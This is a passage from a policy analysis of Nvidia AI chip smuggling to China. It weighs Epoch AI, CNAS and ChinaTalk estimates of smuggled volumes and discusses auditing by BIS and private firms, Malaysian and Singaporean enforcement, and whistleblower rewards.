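AI servers should be much easier to trace than these parts. The price range in the table starts with an alleged smuggling order of 750 servers for $170 million. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports this order and the number of chips sold each year.

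| | Ordinary chips | AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit price | Often a few dollars or less | About $227,000 to $400,000 |
| Number of units | Nearly 1 trillion chips of all kinds sold a year | A tiny fraction of that |
| Number of buyers | Too many for the maker to know, including online customers | Far fewer, though resellers add to them |
| Unique identity | Usually only a part number and a lot or date code | A serial number, and a secret key in recent chips |
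| Need for a powered site | None, since the chip runs inside the weapon | About 10 megawatts for 1,000 servers |

A maker may only be able to trace a lot code to several distributors that received chips from the same batch, but it can trace a serial number to one buyer, as Gigabyte did within days for the rack in Shanghai. A sales contract can also require the buyer of an AI server to present the server for inspection a year later, which would be unreasonable for a two-dollar chip inside a car.

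A register of resales would supply the customer names that chip distributors often don't report, but makers of AI servers would also have to answer trace requests within days. Banning front companies one by one will probably work no better for servers than it has for missile parts.

Banks could help more with AI servers than with electronic parts. The average transaction in the KSE data was worth about $11,000, and a single AI server costs at least 20 times as much. Large payments from a company with no data centre are easier to notice than thousands of small payments for parts.

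Higher prices would also matter more for AI servers than for drone parts. If a drone contains 100 foreign chips at $5 each, paying four times the normal price adds $1,500 to its cost, which an army at war will accept. The same markup on 1,000 servers at $264,108 each would add almost $800 million. That might persuade a Chinese laboratory to buy fewer servers, but it would also give smugglers a very large reward for each delivery.

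Investigators in Ukraine know that a chip reached Russia because they have the chip itself. A smuggled AI server can't be recovered this way, because it stays inside a Chinese data centre that no foreign inspector can enter, and serial numbers seldom appear in loan files. Auditors therefore have to start at the factory and look for servers that buyers can't show them.

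## Estimating how many chips get past the checks

Nobody has carried out that search across the whole industry, so researchers have to use the cases that came to light to estimate how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The most detailed public attempt is the April 2026 report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One B200, a newer chip, counts as about two and a half H100-equivalents.

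The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. It covers only hardware that physically reached China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI has two estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China. The diversion estimate covers chips leaving the legal supply chain and starts with indictments and news investigations. The resale estimate covers chips sold in China and starts with the sellers there. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range of results.

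### From the allegations to an estimate

Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 per cent of the H100-equivalents, with 141,000 and 111,000 respectively.

Some allegations will be wrong, and some smuggling will never come to light. The simplest correction is:

estimated total = alleged amount × share that is accurate ÷ share detected

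Epoch AI's middle values are 80 per cent for accuracy and about 25 per cent for detection:

282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

But the report's median for the diversion side is only about 530,000. Most of the difference comes from discounts that Epoch AI applies to individual cases before the general correction. It counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case, because prosecutors say that most of the servers went to China but specify only $510 million worth. For Megaspeed, it counts from none to all of the 50,000 chips, since they may never have left Southeast Asia. The table uses the middle of each range.

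| Case | Alleged H100-equivalents | Share counted | After the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 75 per cent | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50 per cent | 55,000 |
| All others | 30,000 | 100 per cent | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,000 |

Putting 191,000 into the formula gives about 610,000. That is still above 530,000, but the smaller cases have discounts too, and a simulation's median needn't equal a sum calculated from one value for each input.

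### What share of smuggling comes to light?

The detection rate matters far more than anything else in the formula.

| Detection rate | Estimate from all allegations | Estimate after the case discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25 per cent | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60 per cent | 380,000 | 250,000 |
| 80 per cent | 280,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the diversion side is 180,000 to 1.6 million, which is nearly the same as the last column. So most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling has gone unnoticed.

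The table includes 60 per cent because the report's main text gives a detection range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60. The median is about 25 per cent in both, so the inconsistency mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

Epoch AI's 25 per cent detection rate for chip smuggling is an estimate based partly on tax evasion, where it cites a detection rate of 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where it cites 33 per cent. The rate for smuggling should be higher than the share of shipments that customs officers stop because, as Epoch AI reasonably argues, catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But a tax authority can audit taxpayers at random to find out what its ordinary checks miss, and nobody has done this for AI chips.

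The detection rate is also unlikely to be the same for every case. A scheme worth billions of dollars involves many people and leaves many records, so it is probably easier to notice than someone carrying a few dozen chips in a suitcase. If investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggling on the scale of the two largest cases and 10 per cent of the rest, the estimate falls from 610,000 to about 400,000. But one more undiscovered scheme the size of the Supermicro case would add over 100,000.

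Detection also takes time. The Earthmade Computer indictment of October 2026 concerns shipments in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI's table didn't include the case in April. At the price of the one shipment the indictment describes in detail, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each server held eight. Those chips would add about 3 per cent to the alleged total.

### Counting the sellers in China

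The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters can find the sellers because selling these chips isn't illegal inside China and sellers need customers. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops the next month and spoke to 11.

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, in proportional terms, are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips:

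75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without these sellers, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of chips go through the market, which raises the total to around 146,000. For part of 2025 it allows for much larger sellers, because the Financial Times reported that one had sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months.

The range for each seller is extremely wide, and sellers are a poor source because two brokers may offer the same shipment, or a seller may advertise chips it hopes to find once someone pays. CNAS searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled servers and cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If the other listings were similar, the total would be roughly 100,000 chips. CNAS warns that some listings were probably fake, but it thinks the largest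 sales wouldn't appear online.

The resale side produces a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined figure is 660,000, which is above the midpoint of the two medians (615,000) even though Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion side, whose median is lower. This happens because the model averages random draws from the two sides instead of their medians. Each side occasionally produces a very high number, and averaging that with an ordinary number from the other side still gives a high result.

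Averaging also narrows the range, but this is justified only if the errors on the two sides are different. Both sides use some of the same news reports, and five cases appear in both tables, so the range of uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Three estimates from much the same evidence

CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk have published estimates that look like independent support for Epoch AI's.

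| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 | News reports and online listings |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS's figure for 2024, plus a new model for 2025 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Alleged diversions, plus a resale model based on CNAS's |

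The three estimates share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes its 2024 figure directly from CNAS, and Epoch AI uses CNAS's ranges for sellers and sales. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also both rely on the Supermicro indictment and the same Financial Times investigation. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

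ChinaTalk also counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of them were A100s, which are roughly a third as fast, and converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents. With that correction, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000. Epoch AI's total is higher because it assumes more chips and a larger share of Blackwells.

One piece of news can change these models' estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 after it. Similarly, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) forecast a 50 per cent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. CNAS's later estimate for that year was 11 times that number of chips.

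ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all, including about 900,000 from Chinese makers, 460,000 from legal imports and just over a million rented abroad and used over the internet. On these figures, smuggled chips would be a quarter of the computing power inside China and less than half the amount rented abroad. A second ChinaTalk analysis, which worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI models need, also arrived at about 2.8 million. This agreement gives some support to the total but doesn't show how much of it was smuggled.

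### Newer figures

In November 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move at least 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth $7.5 billion, to China since 2023. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang to move 240,000 Nvidia* breaks this down into $4.6 billion of chips imported through Megaspeed, another $2 billion through its subsidiary Speedmatrix, and further purchases by Shanghai Century Litong.

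The evidence doesn't show that all 240,000 chips were smuggled. The $4.6 billion matches the value of everything Megaspeed was known to have imported by November 2025, and Nvidia said it had found most of those chips in data centres. Outlook India notes that The Information's report covers both hardware shipped to China and computing power rented to Chinese customers from Southeast Asia, and that Reuters couldn't verify it. Reuters separately obtained 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals, worth $13.3 billion. According to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals*, they contain no evidence that hardware went to China. Epoch AI's total already includes Megaspeed, so adding the 240,000 to it would count Megaspeed twice.

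Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smugglers have to deceive Malaysian customs but have less reason to deceive Chinese customs, so smuggling would produce this kind of gap. At about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would be around 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled from all countries in those two years.

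The gap could also have innocent causes. If a server built in Malaysia reaches China through Hong Kong, China may record it as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may not contain AI chips. Still, this evidence is a very useful addition because it doesn't depend on what reporters or prosecutors happened to find.

Searches for individual shipments produce much lower figures. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit, searched trade and procurement records for restricted Nvidia chips and identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, as Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes, so a server declared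 as "computer parts" wouldn't be included.

### How low could the number be?

Nvidia long took the most sceptical position. In 2025 it said there was "no evidence of any chip diversion". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* contrasted this claim with China's busy black market.

Jensen Huang abandoned that position at the Senate hearing in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that he first suspected diversion "around 2025", though several newspapers had described the trade in 2024. His admission settles whether smuggling happens, but he didn't say how many chips were smuggled, and he still doesn't believe that Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

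Even if all this is right, Epoch AI's figure could still be too high. If Megaspeed diverted nothing and the Supermicro defendants sent only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specify, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to about 59,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that 80 per cent of that total was really smuggled and that 25 per cent of smuggling is detected, the estimate would be around 190,000.

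That isn't absurd, but it is probably too low, since prosecutors say "at least" $510 million and describe a scheme that ran much longer than those few weeks. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. That seems too confident, because its own range for diverted chips starts at 180,000 and more than a third of the allegations concern chips that may be in a warehouse.

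Epoch AI judged in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to significantly close the gap with the largest US cloud companies. According to ChinaTalk, smuggled chips may also be hard to run in large clusters because Nvidia won't service them.

### Reading a rise in seizures

After the 2026 seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport, it is tempting to conclude that smuggling through Malaysia is growing. But the number of servers seized depends on two things:

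servers seized = servers smuggled × share caught

In this invented example, seizures double in the second year for three different reasons.

| | Servers smuggled | Share caught | Servers seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 1 per cent | 100 |
| Second year, more smuggling | 20,000 | 1 per cent | 200 |
| Second year, better detection | 10,000 | 2 per cent | 200 |
| Second year, less smuggling but much better detection | 5,000 | 4 per cent | 200 |

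In Malaysia, better detection is at least part of the answer. The country only began requiring a permit in July 2025, so customs officers could not have caught shipments for lacking one before then.

Data on prosecutions are just as easy to misread. A chart of cases by the date of the charges would show Earthmade as part of a surge in 2026, although the alleged shipments had taken place two or three years earlier. The chart should use shipping dates instead, but the most recent years will always look too low because some cases from those years haven't surfaced yet.

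Customs agencies could open some crates at random, and publish how many they opened, to distinguish an increase in smuggling from better-targeted searches. If officers find smuggled servers in 2 of every 1,000 randomly chosen crates one year and 4 the next, smuggling has probably increased. Targeted searches can't show this, because a good tip raises the number of finds even if the amount of smuggling stays the same.

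Chip prices and delivery times in China would also help with the estimate. If enforcement is stopping more chips, the premium that Chinese buyers pay should rise and deliveries should take longer. CNAS found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that smugglers had few problems. Prices also rise with demand, as probably happened when the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, so analysts need to consider them alongside the trade records.

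Comparing lists of cases could give a rough detection rate, much as biologists compare catches to estimate fish populations. Suppose prosecutors uncover 15 smuggling schemes and journalists uncover 20, with five on both lists. The journalists found a third of the prosecutors' schemes. If their 20 schemes are also a third of all schemes, there are about 60 in total. The two groups together found 30, so the detection rate is about 50 per cent. This method would probably overstate the detection rate, because journalists and prosecutors read each other's work and both notice the biggest schemes.

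The best data would come from inspecting a random sample of chips. Suppose makers' records listed a million chips sold to Southeast Asia, and inspectors asked to see 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If owners couldn't produce 200, the number missing across the region would be about 200,000, give or take 25,000. Inspectors would still have to rule out repairs and lawful resales, and the check would miss chips that smugglers bought inside the United States. But the estimate would have a far narrower range than any of the models can produce.

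## Who audits, who pays and what follows a discrepancy

The auditor has to ask to see those 1,000 chips, travel to inspect them and have the authority to insist if an owner refuses. The table compares five candidates for this role.

| | Access | Independence | Skill | Legal power | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Needs the host country's cooperation | Earns nothing from sales, but politicians can intervene | Knows the rules, short of engineers | Licences, fines and the Entity List | US taxpayers |
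| Chipmaker or server builder | Has the serial numbers and can visit customers | Weak, because it profits from the sale | Knows the hardware best | Its contracts, and refusing to supply | The seller, and its customers through prices |
| Accredited private auditor | Whatever the licence or contract allows | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Good at inventories, new to AI servers | None, but can report to BIS | The importer |
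| Host government | Can demand records and enter buildings under its own law | May want to protect a local industry | Knows shipping better than chips | Strong, but only for its own laws | Local taxpayers |
| Whistleblower | Sees what staff hide from inspectors | May want a reward or revenge | Varies | None | The violator, through its fine |

The most practical arrangement is probably for private auditors to do most of the counting. BIS would choose them, recheck some of their work and deal with companies that fail an audit.

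### BIS's money and staff

The administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, nearly double the $235 million the agency received for 2026 (Mondaq, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The House bill would grant the full amount (summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats), while the Senate committee's bill would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Congress hadn't settled on a figure by mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year, when the Senate committee was still releasing funding bills (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

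Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that $151.9 million of the request would pay for 290 new agents and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. These officers visit foreign buyers. Aarne and Grunewald note in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (2026) that one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year on controlled goods of every kind. If checks increased in proportion to the number of officers, BIS would make about 3,900 a year.

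Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). He has said that agents bring in three to ten times what they cost. Even three times $151.9 million would be about $456 million a year, more than the $324 million in BIS penalties that Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports for 2025. Most of the money comes from a few large companies. The chip equipment maker Applied Materials alone agreed to pay $252 million. A front company in Hong Kong has little for BIS to collect, so agents under pressure to raise money would have a reason to leave it alone.

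BIS keeps track of its checks poorly, and hiring more people wouldn't fix that. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) looked at 642 checks on goods sent to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, out of more than nine million exports. It found 99 still open long after staff should have closed them, including 23 visits that nobody had made. BIS's managers learned this from the auditors. The case system can't send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each file to see whether a visit is overdue.

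An earlier audit, of checks related to Russia and Belarus, found that staff had left shipping records or other evidence out of the system in 111 of 157 cases (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026)). In seven cases they couldn't find any documents. A chip inspector needs the serial numbers and photographs from the last visit, so BIS should probably replace this system before it sends out 40 more officers.

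### What to leave to the sellers

Nvidia and the server builders can refuse to supply a customer, which may worry a data centre's operator more than a letter from an auditor would. But they lose business when they find a violation, and Nvidia's own figures for Megaspeed were 50,000 chips short.

Sellers should therefore supply the serial numbers and let someone else count the chips. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that outside auditors review the sellers' checks on their customers. BIS's software would compare the auditors' reports with shipping records and flag any large customer without a report. This would be an inexpensive way to find a seller that had avoided asking its customers questions.

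### Private auditors and who chooses them

No accreditation system for chip auditors exists yet. Under Aarne and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would make importers of certain goods hire an accredited auditor. BIS would approve the auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that didn't follow it. Applicants for accreditation could include the big accountancy firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, chip manufacturers and new specialist firms. BIS could require an audit as a condition of a licence, or drop the licence requirement for buyers that accept one.

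They estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited large sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year:

$2,500,000 ÷ 840 inspections ≈ $3,000 per inspection

$2,500,000 ÷ 1,000,000 chips = $2.50 per chip

That seems too little for a visit that involves flights, opening servers and running attestation. But even at ten times the price, the audits would cost $25 per chip each year, less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly $31,000 that a chip and its share of a server cost. The 95 per cent figure may also be optimistic. Auditors would count the servers and examine a few closely, so they would notice a missing server but probably not a single chip removed from one.

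BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme, by the same uncertain estimate. The budget request works out at about $418,000 per position, so these staff would cost $2.5 million to $5.9 million a year. Supervising the auditors could therefore cost as much as the inspections, but would still take little more than 1 per cent of the requested budget.

The proposal's weakness is that the importer chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that reports missing chips may lose that client and put off others. A smuggler would pay extra for a "friendly" auditor like the one in the Supermicro allegations. Competition could make audits cheaper, as Aarne and Grunewald hope, but it could also make them more lenient. Letting manufacturers act as auditors would make the problem worse, since Nvidia would be checking its own customers.

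BIS could remove most of this conflict by assigning auditors itself. Each importer would pay a fixed fee into a common fund. BIS would pick the importer's auditor at random from its list of firms and assign a new one every year or two. The firm would get the same fee whether it found every chip or none, and it couldn't sell other services to the companies it audited. BIS could keep some price competition by making firms bid for a place on the list.

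BIS would also have to repeat some of the inspections. Rechecking 5 per cent would mean 42 visits a year for every million chips, which even its present staff could manage. A firm that had reported a full count where BIS found empty racks would have to explain the discrepancy.

NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) warns that information supplied by the client can mislead even an honest auditor. The auditor should therefore get the serial numbers from the chip manufacturer.

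BIS already relies on private testers in one part of its chip controls. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter that wants case-by-case review of H200 sales to China must have an independent laboratory test each shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It can't own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the sale beyond its fee. The laboratory chooses which chips to test, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason.

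The rule is a useful precedent for independence, but the exporter still selects the laboratory. Testing chips is also easier than counting them abroad. The laboratory only has to confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, and another laboratory could repeat the test. An auditor in Johor has to establish where chips are on a particular day, which nobody can check a month later. The rule may also offer little experience to learn from, because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

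### What Malaysian law covers

Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule also covers advanced US chips that only pass through the country. It lets Malaysian customs seize a shipment for breaking Malaysian law, without having to decide whether anyone broke US law.

Yet The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it lacks specific laws to stop companies from re-exporting chips. This seems to conflict with the permit rule, which customs officers used at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026. The most likely explanation is that officers can enforce the rule at the border when they find a crate without a permit, but the trade ministry has no way under the rule to track the chips before then. For example, a company that imports 100 servers doesn't have to show a year later that it still has them.

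The government's instruction to follow BIS's November 2026 rule covers only data centres that use chips of five nanometres or below, a figure that refers to the generation of the manufacturing process. The H100 and newer Nvidia chips meet this limit, but the older A100, which the US also controls, uses a seven-nanometre process and seems to fall outside the instruction.

The trade minister's request that Nvidia name its Malaysian buyers is reasonable, but Nvidia's list would leave out many of the companies that matter. Gigabyte sold the rack that turned up in Shanghai, so Malaysia should also ask the server builders to name their buyers.

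### Singapore and the Aperia case

Singapore prosecutes people for lying to suppliers, but not for breaching unilateral US controls. Its case against a group of server traders shows how far such prosecutions can extend.

In July, prosecutors charged Aperia International and three other companies with making false claims when they bought servers. They have since brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a Chinese citizen who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Tom's Hardware reports that Aperia sold those two companies 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The two companies allegedly had reason to believe that the servers were linked to a crime by Aperia. Six companies and five people now face charges, and the court has not yet decided any of the cases.

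If Aperia got the servers by fraud, they are the proceeds of a crime, and someone who buys them with good reason to suspect this can be guilty too. Investigators haven't established where the servers ended up, but the prosecutors don't need to show that the servers reached China or that anyone broke a US rule.

Shi faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000 on each charge. The fines could total S$20.5 million, far less than the roughly US$240 million that 917 servers would cost at the price on the Shanghai customs form. Prison and the loss of property are stronger deterrents. The authorities have blocked the sale of a property worth about S$55 million and taken around S$1 million from bank accounts.

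Singapore's approach doesn't cover a company that honestly tells Dell it will use the servers itself, then sells them to a Chinese buyer a year later, because the company hasn't lied to Dell. Sellers therefore have good reason to make buyers promise in writing to report any later sale, though breaking that promise may only be a matter for a civil court.

### Whose law applies?

Malaysians have no vote on US export rules, yet a Malaysian company now needs US permission to sell a server to another company in Malaysia, and a US agency may want to see its customer records. American companies would presumably object if Malaysian inspectors asked for the same. Malaysian companies have the strongest complaint about servers they bought before November 2026, because they couldn't have known that they would later need a licence to resell them locally.

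The United States defends its checks abroad by saying that "the law follows the goods", a phrase from US guidance that Avellar and Grunewald quote. It can decide which technology leaves the country and on what terms, and a buyer that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. BIS notifies the host government or the company, and its officers arrange the visit through the US embassy. They don't enter by force, but if the government or company refuses the visit, BIS can restrict future sales.

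This is a fair answer to a buyer that accepted the conditions before paying, but it is less convincing when the conditions change afterwards or when the buyer has no good alternative to Nvidia.

Joint inspections, like the one BIS and Singaporean police carried out at Megaspeed, would avoid much of the dispute. Malaysian officials could lead the visits in Johor, keep the commercial records in Malaysia and give BIS only the serial numbers and the results. In return, BIS could get the server builders to tell Malaysia who their customers are. A government that wanted to protect a local company could still warn it before a visit, so BIS should wait until the day of the visit to choose which serial numbers to check.

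### Paying people to report smuggling

A warehouse worker who saw colleagues putting false labels on replica servers would know more than an inspector who arrived the next morning. The worker can currently report it to a Justice Department pilot programme that covers export violations and may pay a reward (National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*).

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a programme at BIS to reward people who provide original information that leads to a fine. They would get 10 to 30 per cent of what BIS collects, which for a $95 million penalty like Cadence's would be $9.5 million to $28.5 million. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports, and would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible one (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The bill would also forbid employers from punishing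 staff for reporting.

It is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. IAPS's *Issue Brief* expects the chip version to pay for itself too. That seems likely if people report big companies. The programme is less likely to help with small smugglers, because the people who report them get nothing if BIS can't collect the fine. The House version, as introduced, pays only when BIS collects more than $1 million (PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

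That version would let non-US citizens claim rewards, which matters because many of the people who handle diverted chips work in Asia. But an American ban on retaliation may not protect them. A technician in Kuala Lumpur who loses a job for talking to BIS would have to rely on Malaysian law.

The Senate passed its version in May 2026, but the House still has to pass the bill before this Congress ends in January. Eastland names three chip bills as additions to the annual defence package, including the Chip Security Act but not this one.

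Its 60-day deadline would also add to BIS's workload. The head of BIS told Congress in July that investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle. A tip may be mistaken or malicious, so someone still has to check the servers before BIS acts on it.

### When the numbers don't match

If an auditor in Kuala Lumpur expects 20 servers and finds eight, as in the earlier hypothetical shipment, the response should get tougher only as the evidence gets stronger.

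| Step | Evidence needed | How an honest firm clears itself |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Any mismatch between the list and the count | Stops deleting files and hands over copies |
| Ask for an explanation by a deadline | The serial numbers of the 12 missing servers | Shows the servers, or an outsider's record of where each one went |
| Stop shipments | No good answer by the deadline, or signs of forgery | Accounts for all 12, after which deliveries resume |
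| Notify BIS | A gap that the firm hasn't explained | Sends BIS the same records it gave the auditor |
| Inspect | Reason to think the records are incomplete or false | Lets inspectors choose servers and see them at once |
| Fine, list or prosecute | Depends on the sanction | Challenges the evidence, or asks BIS to remove it from the list |

The auditor should copy the access logs, camera footage and rack inventory before asking about the missing servers, because asking would alert a guilty owner. If the auditor has already found a replica or a forged lease, it is better to report it to BIS without asking, so that the owner has no time to stage the site as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did.

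In other cases the firm should get a chance to explain the discrepancy. A week should be enough, since Gigabyte matched the Shanghai rack to its sales records within three days. The explanation has to account for every serial number. If the maker confirms that it took back three of the 12 servers for repair and the auditor sees the other nine in a warehouse, the auditor can close the case. A letter from the firm's own lawyers, like Megaspeed's census, would not be enough unless outsiders could check it.

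Gigabyte has asked its Malaysian customer to explain and says it will halt supplies if it confirms a breach. The customer can therefore keep receiving equipment for as long as it delays its answer. A seller should pause deliveries if the customer misses the deadline to respond, since resuming deliveries is easier than recovering shipped equipment. By then the seller also has good reason to suspect diversion, so sending more servers could make it liable.

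After an inspection, BIS rates the result as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. An unfavourable rating means BIS found signs of a violation. BIS should then open an investigation and put the company on an internal watch list, which triggers closer screening of later licence applications. A check is unverified if the officer couldn't complete it, perhaps because the company refused entry or couldn't be found. BIS can then warn exporters by adding the company to its public Unverified List. The company can get off that list by letting BIS finish the check.

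BIS often fails to add companies to the Unverified List after unverified checks. Of the 94 such checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, only eight led to a listing. One company had ignored BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General).

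BIS needs the least evidence to put a company on the Entity List, because a significant risk of diversion is enough. To fine a company, it must show that a violation occurred. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) put the maximum civil penalty at about $374,000 per violation, roughly the price of one server. BIS can instead fine the company twice the value of the deal if that is more. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the law deliberately, and prosecutors also have to get the defendant into an American court.

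BIS may also run out of time. By law, it must bring a case within five years of the violation, and it usually takes four to five years to investigate and close one. If a server left Malaysia in 2026 and its serial number surfaced in 2029, investigators would have only two years left. BIS has asked Congress to extend the limit to ten years.

Delays at BIS also harm companies that have done nothing wrong. Of the overdue checks on goods sent to China and Hong Kong, 38 had been open for more than a year, mostly because staff hadn't rated completed visits. A company that had shown the inspector everything could still be waiting for an answer. BIS should give each company a written decision by a fixed date, and the seller should be able to resume deliveries as soon as the company is cleared.
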